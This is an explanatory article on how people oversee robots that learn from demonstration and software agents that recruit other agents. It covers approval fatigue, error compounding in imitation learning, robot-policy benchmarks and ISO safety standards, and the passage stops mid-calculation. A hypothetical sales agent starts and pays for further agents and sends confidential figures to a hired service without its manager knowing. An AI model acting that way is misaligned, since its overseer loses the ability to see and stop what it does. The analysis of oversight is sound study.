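# Human oversight of machine-formed teams of robots and software agents

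## What is a machine-formed team, and what does overseeing one involve?

A machine-formed team is a group of robots or software agents in which software, or the agents themselves, chose the members or assigned the roles. Human oversight is a person's ability to see what machines do, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. A system's overseer is the person responsible for doing this. Oversight is easiest when people make the decisions in advance, with an engineer writing the robot's program and a manager choosing who or what will work on a job. Some machines now make part of these decisions while they run. For example, some robots learn tasks from the workers around them, and some software agents bring in other agents to help.

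### A robot with a new task, an agent with new helpers

At a made-to-order plastics business, robots tend the 3D printers overnight, removing print beds, operating latches and pressing controls. Their supplier, Reimagine Robotics, trained them to do this, and the customer's staff then used the same platform to automate washing, curing and drying. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), which relays the company's media release, a worker shows the robot what to do, watches it try, and corrects it on the spot. A robot like this that works at the same bench as its teacher, with no fence between them, is a collaborative robot, or cobot.

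Learning from demonstration means training a robot from examples of a task that a person or another robot performs. The training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Demonstrations now take less time. Fox News' *Robots learn 1,000 tasks in one day from a single demo* reports that researchers taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks, with one demonstration for each, in under 24 hours of demonstration time. Their system splits a task into lining up with an object and then handling it, and it reuses what it learned from earlier tasks when it learns a new one. What the arm does after a new demonstration therefore depends partly on earlier demonstrations, which someone else may have given.

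The software example is hypothetical. A sales manager asks an agent for a report on the packaging market in six countries. The agent divides up the work, starts two more agents to search the web, passes the numbers to a third for statistical analysis, and pays another company to use its translation agent. The manager's only involvement is making the request and reading the finished report.

An agent here is a robot or program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. The manager's agent is a language-model agent, which means it is software that makes decisions using a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) and can use tools such as a search engine. It is also the coordinator because it assigns work to the others. The roster is the list of members and their roles at a given moment. In this case, it grew from one member to five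 after the manager had stopped looking.

In both scenes, behaviour takes shape after people last approved the system. The printing robots did not yet wash or dry anything when they were accepted, and whoever allowed the manager to use her agent had probably never heard of the translation service. But teaching changes what an existing machine does, whereas recruiting changes which agents are involved. The group of five agents would be new even if each one behaved exactly as its maker found in testing. How well workers spot a badly taught grip is therefore weak evidence of whether a manager will notice a fifth agent.

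When people teach a robot by demonstration, they can give final approval after the demonstration instead of before it. ČT24's *Čeští vědci umí převádět pohyby lidí na návod pro roboty* describes a Czech bathtub factory where a worker shows how to spray a tub with glass fibre, using a mock spray gun fitted with a two-lens camera, a gyroscope and an accelerometer. Software turns the motion into a robot program. Staff check the program in simulation and adjust it if part of the tub is missing before a programmer loads it into the robot. Programming there used to take three to four weeks and now takes a few days. The check gives up some of the speed that on-the-spot correction could offer, but it lets someone see the finished behaviour before the robot carries it out.

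### What makes a group a team

Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not they share a goal. A team is a narrower category. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, discusses mixed-agent groups, in which computer agents act alongside people. It counts a group as collaborating only if all participants share an overarching goal. A self-driving car has to coordinate with other drivers and with pedestrians, but they have no common destination, so they are not a team.

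A shared goal lets an overseer judge each member by whether its work serves that goal, such as the report or the finished print. In traffic, where the parties share no goal, she can only check whether they keep out of each other's way. It is unclear whether the hired translation agent shares the team's goal, since it works on the report only as long as somebody pays, and its operator may have given it other instructions. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) adds that members of a human-AI team work interdependently and that at least one of them is human. By that standard, the manager who submits a request and goes to lunch is more a customer of the team than a member of it.

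Sharing a goal is also not enough to make a machine good at teamwork. In the classic model of a single agent, the agent acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next, treating other agents as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Systems* explains that an agent needs some representation of what the others believe and can do in order to work in a group, and early research showed that designers have to build this in from the start because they could not add it later. This is a real concern for teams that form at run time, because a coordinator can add a program built to work alone without making it any better at teamwork.

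### Three degrees of machine selection

How much of the roster do machines settle? The answers fall into three degrees, and it helps to give each a name.

In a hand-picked team, a person chooses the members. Yurrita and colleagues call this person the team designer, the equivalent of a manager in a human team, and note that in practice a development team and a project manager may share the role. A hand-picked team can still change how it works. Reimagine Robotics worked with process engineers on a cell of three robots that takes apart used hard drives, and according to Evertiq, the people and robots there keep changing the workflow as they work.

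In a pool-picked team, people approve the candidates and software chooses among them for each job. The candidates may be people. *Multi-Agent Systems* describes methods for disaster response and online forums that infer from someone's past interactions which tasks to give them. Even a small pool can produce many teams that the person who approved the candidates never reviewed. If a warehouse approves twelve robots and a dispatch program fills four different roles from them, there are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 possible rosters.

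In a self-recruited team, the agents bring in others or regroup on their own, whether by auction, by negotiation or on a coordinator's order. The market report is an example. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even for a single agent, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions before deployment, because developers build agents to be flexible. A self-recruited team also has no fixed list of members, so an overseer can't know in advance which agents will take part.

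These degrees measure how much the overseer can know beforehand, not how dangerous the team is. A hand-picked pair of agents with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a dozen self-recruited agents that summarise news articles.

### In the loop and on the loop

An overseer is "in the loop" when she acts inside the machine's decision cycle, typically by approving each action before it happens, and "on the loop" when she watches the system run and intervenes when needed. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) uses the terms this way, as do the sections that follow. Usage varies, however. The European expert group whose 2019 guidelines are summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* also counted involvement in a system's design as being on the loop.

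The worker who watches a cobot's first attempt, ready to correct it, is on the loop. If the robot must wait for her approval before running a new task, she is in the loop for that approval. The sales manager would be in the loop if her agent had to ask her before recruiting each new agent, and on the loop if a screen showed her the agents as they joined.

It is often safer for an agent to ask for approval before acting, but after many requests users can develop what Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that approval that has become routine provides no oversight at all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, while someone who sees every step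 may miss the important one among hundreds. If the agent asks only after an irreversible act, the person is merely being notified, as when a manager learns of the translation service after it has received the confidential figures.

The main argument in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) for watching, rather than approving each action beforehand, is that it scales better. People also seem to move towards watching on their own. Anthropic studied customers' use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that new users approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience, according to a summary that CFA UK reposted. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that they have a better sense of when to step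 in. That may be right, but people who no longer check beforehand may also find more to interrupt. The figures describe a company's own product and mostly one kind of work, and counts of interruptions don't measure how many errors went unnoticed.

When a robot learns from corrections, a person who intervenes may also change the system she oversees, which the two terms do not capture. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons she authorises action, and in machine learning she supplies feedback for further training. The worker beside the cobot prevents harm and supplies feedback at the same time, because her correction stops the immediate mistake and may also alter the robot's policy.

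### When oversight is effective

Having a person in either position does not guarantee effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people oversee machines mainly to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome. For a factory robot, this might take a stop button, but one that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option". She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what her possible interventions would lead to. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. A worker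 who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before the robot hits a colleague, still counts as self-controlled. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, because she could see a risk and be able to avert it but not care enough to act.

The first three conditions are Sterz and colleagues' requirements for moral responsibility. This connects oversight to the responsibility gap, the claim that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

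The two scenes fall short of the conditions in different ways. The worker next to the cobot can see the arm and reach the button, but her epistemic access to what she has just taught it is weak, because she fixed the grip on one print bed and may not know whether the robot will now handle the latch differently. The manager's position is worse. She can close the window on her screen, but whether that halts an agent on another company's servers depends on how the connection was built. She also cannot decide to halt an agent she has never heard of.

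Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since a hiring tool and a robot arm call for different amounts. That is reasonable for a definition, but the four conditions alone aren't enough to determine whether a given arrangement meets them. They also don't show that people can meet them, and the paper itself reports the criticism that evidence for people's ability to supervise AI systems is thin and mixed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring what overseers achieve: whether they detect errors, how well and how fast they intervene, what mental load they carry, and whether the system recovers.

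*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It also includes monitoring in the definition of oversight, whereas Sterz and colleagues treated monitoring a system's performance as an extra duty. The newer definition suits machine-formed teams better, because finding out which robots and software agents are on the team is already a good part of the work. The framework also divides oversight into layers. One person intervenes in real time, others look at patterns over weeks and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. When a team is picked from a pool, approving the pool belongs to the slower work of redesign, and whoever approves it may never meet the person who watches the team run.

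### Observability, predictability, directability

Sterz's conditions describe the overseer, and research on human-robot teamwork has produced a matching set of requirements for the machine and its interface. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) give the standard statement of these requirements in *Coactive Design*, which examines what people and robots need from each other when one's actions depend on the other's.

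Observability means that each party shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means that each party can direct others and take direction, which ranges from commands and role assignments to warnings. All three apply to both people and robots, so the robot must also be able to observe and predict what the person does.

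Johnson and colleagues find the same needs in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a team of scientists worked with a distant robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot execute their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also did not understand why it made certain decisions. Only the robot could perform some actions, and the scientists had no way to control them.

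Observability and predictability contribute to epistemic access, and directability contributes to causal power. Nothing on the list corresponds to self-control or fitting intentions because no interface can supply them, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a more motivating job makes good intentions more likely. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites a version of the list from joint activity theory that has common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share, instead of observability. An agent that has just joined a team has had little time to acquire common ground.

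Johnson and colleagues want designers to aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A worker can observe some of what a cobot is doing by watching it move, but each new lesson puts its predictability in doubt. Software agents have no body to watch, so someone has to build even the simplest view of them, such as a current roster. A complete transcript of the messages among five agents would be a poor substitute for that view.

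## Can people predict what a robot will do after it has learned from demonstrations and co-workers?

A worker who has just taught a cobot knows what she showed it, so she can probably predict what it will do while conditions stay close to those of the lesson. But the robot's own small errors can lead it into different conditions, and its policy may also draw on what other robots have learned.

### From a demonstration to a policy

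Teaching a robot by demonstration begins with recording the task. The teacher can take hold of the robot's arm and move it through the task, a method called kinesthetic teaching. *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* (Mehak, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to prefer this method. Nobody has to translate a human arm's motion into a robot's, the teacher cannot demonstrate a movement the robot cannot make, and the robot's built-in sensors do all the recording.

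Other teachers control the robot remotely. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), operators steered one robot by moving a second arm whose movements it copied, and another through a virtual-reality headset. A teacher can also do the job herself while sensors record her, as in the Czech bathtub factory. This is easiest for her, but software has to adapt her movements to the robot's different body.

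The recording is a long list that pairs the sensor readings at each moment, such as camera images and joint angles, with the action the teacher took at that moment. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, a supervised learning program adjusts the policy until its output for each observation is close to the teacher's action. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) describes two alternatives. The software can learn a model of how the task works and a reward function, which scores outcomes, and derive a policy from both. Or it can learn what must be true before each action and what changes after it, and then plan a sequence of actions. Either way, the robot may reach the teacher's goal by a route the teacher did not take.

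The robot then runs the policy, reading its sensors and acting many times a second. Each observation now depends on what the robot did a moment earlier, whereas during training every observation came from the teacher's run.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose the robot grips a print bed slightly off-centre, so that the bed tilts. The teacher never tilted one, so the recording contains no example of how to level it. The policy still outputs an action, but probably a worse one than usual, and the tilt may grow over the next few steps, taking the robot further from anything the teacher demonstrated.

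Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the teacher's, averaged over the situations the teacher met. Each step carries a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. Then:

J(policy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

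A rough argument shows where the square comes from. The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, so the probability that it makes one is roughly Tε. After that mistake it may not recover for the rest of the run, which can last up to T steps and add a penalty of 1 at each. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

For a task of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the extra cost could reach 100² × 0.001 = 10. If no mistake led to others, it would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles the smaller figure but quadruples the larger one, so it makes sense to test a new lesson on a short task before a long one.

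These figures are upper limits, so the actual number of mistakes could be lower. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for a program that predicts a sequence after training on correct previous outputs. With the same T and ε, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, which is roughly half the limit but still 47 times as many as isolated slips would cause. On a task where slips are easier to recover from, such as one where the part drops into a guide rail, the number could be close to 0.1.

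Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Like ordinary imitation learning, it starts by training a policy on the teacher's demonstrations. The robot then runs that policy while software records the situations it gets into, including those caused by its mistakes. For each situation, the teacher supplies the action she would have taken. The software adds her answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

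With DAgger, the limit on the extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If she can recover in a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 1, the earlier numbers give 0.1 plus the constant, against 10 for plain imitation. But if she cannot recover, for example because the robot has dropped a glass, u can grow in proportion to T, and the advantage disappears. The comparison also assumes that ε is 0.001 for both methods, although DAgger's ε covers the awkward situations that the robot itself created, where such a low error rate may be harder to achieve.

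Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. Crashes in a game are harmless, but on a shop floor the method requires a half-trained robot to make its mistakes near people. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee to hold also grows roughly with the length of the task. A worker who corrects a cobot on the spot does something similar on a small scale, since her corrections apply to situations that the robot reached by itself. She also sees where it fails, unlike a teacher who records perfect demonstrations and then leaves.

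Counting right and wrong actions makes sense for a game with a handful of buttons, but a joint angle can take any value, so the angle a learned policy chooses will almost never exactly match the teacher's. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews later theoretical findings. With a limited set of actions, compounding appears to be milder, and Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the training objective alone may remove the penalty for long tasks. For continuous motion, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors can grow exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure rules this out.

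According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), error can grow by a factor of 2^H over a task of H steps, or about a million after 20 steps. Many current policies output a short run of actions at once, known as a chunk. For smooth and deterministic motion, the worst-case error with chunking still grows at least as fast as (k+1)^(H/k), where k is the length of the chunk. With chunks of five actions, this is a factor of 1,296 after 20 steps. The same paper finds that a delayed policy, which recomputes its action at every step, does about as well as chunking, so the benefit of chunking does not come from making fewer decisions.

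A low ε is of limited use to the worker because it covers only the situations in the demonstrations. A robot can perform almost perfectly in those situations and still fail soon after it enters a different one.

### The motion shown and the motion learned

Even a robot that succeeds may move in a way its teacher did not expect. Eder and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and structure were different, which changed the dynamics of the task. Copying a person's movements exactly is often not enough to do a job, so the software has to capture the objective and find a motion that achieves it with the robot's body.

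Somebody who watched that demonstration could have predicted that the pendulum would end upright, but not the path the robot's hand would take. The path matters more to a person standing next to the arm. Eder and colleagues expect behaviour to differ more when teacher and learner differ more physically, and they warn that a safety assessment of the demonstration may no longer hold for the learned motion. Guiding the arm by hand should reduce the difference, since the teacher then demonstrates with the robot's own body, but filming her bare hands does not.

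### Policies built on vision-language models

Many of the newest robot policies are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model already trained on images and text and train it further to output robot motions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, of which 860 million belong to a separate part that produces the motion. The policy takes in up to four camera views, the robot's joint positions and a prompt, and outputs the next 50 actions. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these, at 50 actions a second, before switching to a newly computed set, so it switches two or three times a second.

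A five-minute job at that pace has 15,000 steps. Ai and colleagues report that robots running π0.7 can complete new kitchen jobs of up to five minutes when a person coaches them through each stage, so errors do not usually grow exponentially.

A worker who gives such a robot an instruction supplies only part of its prompt. Another model may break "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps such as "open the fridge door". A third model can generate pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the policy uses as goals. The prompt also specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes, because the training data include clumsy and failed attempts, with labels for how good each one was. Without the labels, adding lower-quality data could make the policy worse.

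If a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on its data will often repeat that behaviour even when a person asks for something else. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking for the reverse of what the training data showed, with rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish. Anyone who expected their older models to follow these instructions would often have been wrong, but π0.7 did much better.

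In the company's tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A worker would want to know whether her request counts as new. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that even they find this hard to determine, because such a large dataset may contain related skills that nobody collected on purpose.

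Nguyen and colleagues ran a much harder test in September and October 2026. Operators took robots to 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts, parks and factories, and made up tasks using objects they found there. They ran two models in turn on the same robot and setup, without knowing which was which, and recorded how much of the task each completed. The 5,699 comparisons covered five vision-language-action policies and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). None of the eight had been trained on these specific tasks.

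No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six kinds of task, which ranged from picking things up to using tools. Attempts succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. MolmoAct2 outperformed the other four models. Several of the researchers had helped to build it, so it matters that the operators didn't know which model they were judging.

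In a second test, operators recorded 100 demonstrations of every task at the test site on the same robot, and each robot policy trained on them first. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, then completed 84% of its attempts on the Franka, a single research arm, and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. No policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot. The two tests used different tasks and different starting versions of the policies, so the gap between 13% and 84% doesn't measure the effect of the 100 demonstrations.

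The averages hide something that matters more for prediction. All five policies learned from the same demonstrations on the Franka arm, and these are their success rates on three of its tasks, with 25 attempts at each:

| Policy | Open a drawer | Put a marker in a holder | Close a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 64% | 76% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| MolmoAct2 | 0% | 88% | 28% |
| G0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
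| LingBot-VLA v2 | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Watching every demonstration would not have revealed that LingBot-VLA v2 would always open the drawer and never place the marker, or that MolmoAct2 would do almost the opposite. The policies also failed in different ways. MolmoAct2 nearly closed the laptop in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven, while G0.5 failed to get the lid halfway down in 24. Earlier performance was also a poor predictor, since π0.5 ranked last of the five on this arm without task-specific training and first with it. On the two-armed robot, the evaluators stopped one policy for safety reasons after a single attempt at a drawer, and another after nine attempts at a microwave door.

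General-purpose models are just as uneven. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48% on a set of robot tasks, about three percentage points above the highest-ranked public robot policy. It succeeded 60% of the time on one pushing task where no public policy reached 1%, but failed every time on another task where the best policy reached 90%. An overseer who has seen the model do a difficult task can't assume it will succeed at one that looks easier.

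*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compared familiar with unfamiliar conditions more directly. A policy called ACT succeeded in 18% of attempts under conditions like those in its training and in 8% under changed ones. The drop is consistent with theory, but the samples were small (about nine successes in 50 attempts and three in 40), and the changed conditions covered fewer tasks.

Burn, Short and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, conclude that industry should for now use large models mainly to plan the work and leave final control of the arm to conventional software. Their reason is that engineers find it difficult to validate such models for tasks where an error could hurt someone. Conventional control would make the robot's movements easier to keep within set limits, but the plan could still surprise a worker.

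### Learning from co-workers and from other robots

A robot may keep learning from the people it works with. *Multi-Agent Systems* describes work by Knox and Stone in which people gave an agent positive or negative signals while it also learned by trial and error. A robot that is still learning this way is hard to predict because, as Eder and colleagues point out, it has to try undesirable actions as well as desirable ones to find out which is which.

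In cross-training, a person and a robot learn from each other by swapping roles. Suppose the robot normally positions a part and the worker fastens it. For a few rounds she positions and the robot fastens, and then they switch back. Her actions in the robot's role show how she would like the job done, and she can watch the robot in her role to see what its policy assumes about her part of the work. The method is unusual because it trains the person's expectations along with the robot's policy. *Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues built a decision model that evolves through such swaps, and that cross-training outperformed other ways of training, but the essay doesn't give the size of the advantage.

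Skills can also transfer from one robot to another, in which case the worker may have had no part in the teaching. Ai and colleagues had laundry-folding data from a small two-armed robot but none from the UR5e, a larger and heavier pair of industrial arms. Running π0.7, the larger robot still folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts when they first tried the task on that robot.

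The larger robot, a UR5e, folded cloth differently from the people who had demonstrated the task on a smaller robot. Those operators often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper and pressed it against the table before lifting, while the policy on the UR5e used a vertical grasp, which suits its longer arms better. In another task, people had used one arm of the small robot to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in, but the UR5e used a single arm to drop the shirt in from above. Both changes are sensible, but a worker who relied on the original demonstrations would have predicted the wrong movements.

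π0.7's training data include runs by earlier policies, some of which had improved through trial and error, and it acquired part of their skill. Because some of what it learned did not come directly from a person, a worker who wants to know why the arm moves as it does may have no human teacher to ask.

Policies also transfer unreliably to unfamiliar robots. *OmniAct* (2026) tested a single policy on simulated robot bodies it had not been trained on. The policy succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 episodes, about five percentage points more than the next best method.

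### When a better version is harder to work with

An update can improve a robot's average performance and still make it harder to work with. For example, a cobot that hands parts to a worker might succeed in 90 of 100 handovers. All ten failures involve oily parts, so the worker has learned to steady those. After an update, the cobot succeeds in 95 of 100 handovers, including all the oily parts, but drops five dry parts that it used to hand over safely. The worker still steadies the oily parts, which no longer need it, and has no warning before the cobot drops a dry one.

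One measure of this is the share of previously successful cases that still succeed. Here it is 85 out of 90, or about 94%. Readers could not work this out from the average success rate alone.

*Multi-Agent Systems* describes the problem as a trade-off between performance and compatibility, in which people may lose trust in a system when its predictions stop working for them. Jonathan Martinez and colleagues developed algorithms that tailor each update to the individual user. These updates were more accurate and matched people's expectations better than a single update for everyone, so the trade-off is not always as strict as it looks.

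That research concerned machine learning predictions. With a shared robot arm, however, a personal update for each of two workers on different shifts makes the same arm behave in two ways. Each worker may predict her own version well, but a supervisor walking past needs to know whose version is running to predict what the arm will do.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Roboticists distinguish predictable motion from motion that is easy to read, though people often call the latter predictable too. The distinction comes from work by Anca Dragan and colleagues. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out early from the movement.

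Predictability and legibility can conflict. Suppose an arm can reach for either of two latches that sit side by side. The most predictable path to the left latch is a straight line, but the first half of that line looks much like the path to the right latch. A legible movement would swing out to the left at the start to make the target clear. This detour might look odd to the worker who ordered the left latch, but it would help a colleague who had not heard the order.

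A robot that mostly works with its own teacher should therefore move predictably, while one that works among people who come and go needs legible motion more. Gaze can serve the same purpose. Eder and colleagues argue that people will expect a robot with a head and eyes to look at what it is working on, and towards a source of danger as a warning.

Both properties concern a movement that is about to happen or has already begun. Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" much more broadly, to mean behavior regular enough for others to plan around. If a robot's motion is perfectly legible, a bystander can see a second ahead that it is reaching for the wrong latch. She may be able to stop it, but she could not have predicted the mistake the day before.

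### Does it help to show people what the robot has learned?

A teacher who could see what a robot had and had not learned would know which demonstration to give next. Without that information, people teach rather poorly. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports experiments with 30 and 36 participants, who had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Evaluating their teaching and giving them feedback improved their teaching efficiency by roughly 169–180% over unguided teaching.

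The robot can give some of this feedback itself. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested feedback that indicated which next action was best under the robot's current estimate of the teacher's preferences. One experiment used a virtual character, and the other used a real robot, the PR2, which indicated the action with its gaze. The feedback could improve both the quality of the teaching and the teachers' understanding of the robot's capabilities. For oversight, the better understanding may matter more, because a teacher who knows the robot's limits can judge when to stay close.

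*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes a case study that compared different ways of telling a teacher what the robot was learning. When the robot communicated this explicitly, people's teaching more often matched the part of the task the robot was attempting, and the robot appeared to learn more accurately. The method of communication had a statistically significant effect on the robot's error (p < .001), although the p-value does not measure the size of the improvement. Participants' trust in the robot also depended on the method. More trust is welcome only if the robot communicates accurately, because a worker who trusts a misleading display may stand too close to the arm.

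Explaining how a robot learns in general is a different kind of help from showing what a particular robot has learned so far. In 2023, Mehak and colleagues proposed an experiment on the first kind. They planned to give one group extra instructions on how the robot learns from demonstrations, and to compare that group's teaching with that of people given only general instructions. They also wanted to measure mental workload, with a questionnaire and by tracking pupil size, because responsibility for a robot's progress can be a burden. They thought research on robot teaching had focused on the robot's performance and neglected the teacher's.

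The people in these experiments had taught the robot themselves, so they knew what they had tried to teach it. A colleague on the next shift knows less. She needs to know what the robot can now do, who or what taught it, and whether it has changed since she last worked with it. She can't learn any of this from the robot's glance towards its next target.

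## How can a robot be declared safe before anyone knows what it will be taught?

Engineers normally assess a robot's safety after designing its task. They list the hazards of the task, estimate how likely each is to hurt someone and how badly, and add protection where the risk is too high. A worker who later teaches the robot a new task may create hazards that were not on the list.

Eder and colleagues described this conflict in 2014, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The draft called for the hardware, software, workplace and task to be in their final form before the risk assessment. It also assumed that experts could predict every hazardous condition before the robot started work. When a robot is taught on the job, the worker chooses the task and is also the person the assessment is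 meant to protect. Eder and colleagues concluded that the learning process needs safety assurance, and that each newly learned task needs its own, even if the demonstration was safe.

### What the 2025 standards changed

ISO published the specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. In February 2025 it issued new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 is for integrators, who add the gripper, the program and the surrounding equipment for a particular job. Part 2 now contains most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066.

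ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2, on the grounds that only an application can be validated as collaborative. An application includes the robot and its tool, the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program. A learned policy serves as the task program, so teaching the robot something new apparently changes the application even if the hardware stays the same. The revision has therefore made the 2014 problem more explicit without solving it.

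The UR5e is the arm that folded shirts using skills from a smaller robot. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified it to the 2011 edition of Part 1. The certificate covers the robot and its built-in safety functions, and it does not depend on the task the arm is given. Whoever adds a tool and puts the arm to work is responsible for the risk assessment.

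Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, points out that Part 2 also applies to companies that buy equipment and assemble it themselves, although they may not think so. She works for Universal Robots and chaired the ISO group responsible for the standard. By the same reasoning, the staff at the plastics business who taught their robots to wash and dry parts may have taken on an integrator's duties.

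The new Part 1 also affects how people teach robots. Universal Robots explains that the handheld control unit must now have a three-position switch, which lets the robot move only while the operator holds it in the middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. Robots must also run in either manual or automatic mode, which ends a common practice of mixing the two. These changes make teaching safer, but they may slow down on-the-spot corrections if the worker has to change modes to adjust a movement and change back to see the result.

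Robots sold under the 2011 edition can keep working under their original certificates, so for years many factories will have some robots certified under each edition. Part 2 doesn't apply to household robots, such as one that learns to clean a family's kitchen, or to service robots that the public can approach.

### Limiting the force of a contact

Power and force limiting, one of the two main protections, lets people and robots touch. Sensors detect contact, and the robot stops before the force or pressure exceeds a set limit. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, says the robot may also reverse so that a person can get free.

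ISO lists limits for two types of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something solid. In transient contact, it strikes a part of the body that is free to recoil. The limits are hard to set because, as Eder and colleagues note, the effect of a collision varies by body part and by person. They suggest that a robot may need calibrating to its operator before work starts.

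Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, so it depends on what the robot is holding. An arm that pushes with 100 newtons through a flat pad of 10 cm² exerts 10 newtons per cm². The same push through an edge of 0.1 cm² exerts 1,000 newtons per cm², although a force sensor would give the same reading in both cases. EU-OSHA therefore restricts the method to robots with safe materials, soft surfaces and no sharp edges. A cobot that was safe with a padded gripper may become unsafe when a worker teaches it to use a scraper.

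### Keeping a distance

The other protection, speed and separation monitoring, aims to prevent contact with a moving robot. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar track the person, and the robot stops if she comes closer than a minimum distance. That distance must be long enough for the robot to come to rest before she reaches it, even if they are moving towards each other. In simplified notation, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 is:

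S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

S is the minimum distance, v_h is the person's speed, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while stopping. C combines the allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the robot stops in another 0.3 s and travels 0.15 m while stopping, and the allowances come to 0.2 m.

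- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
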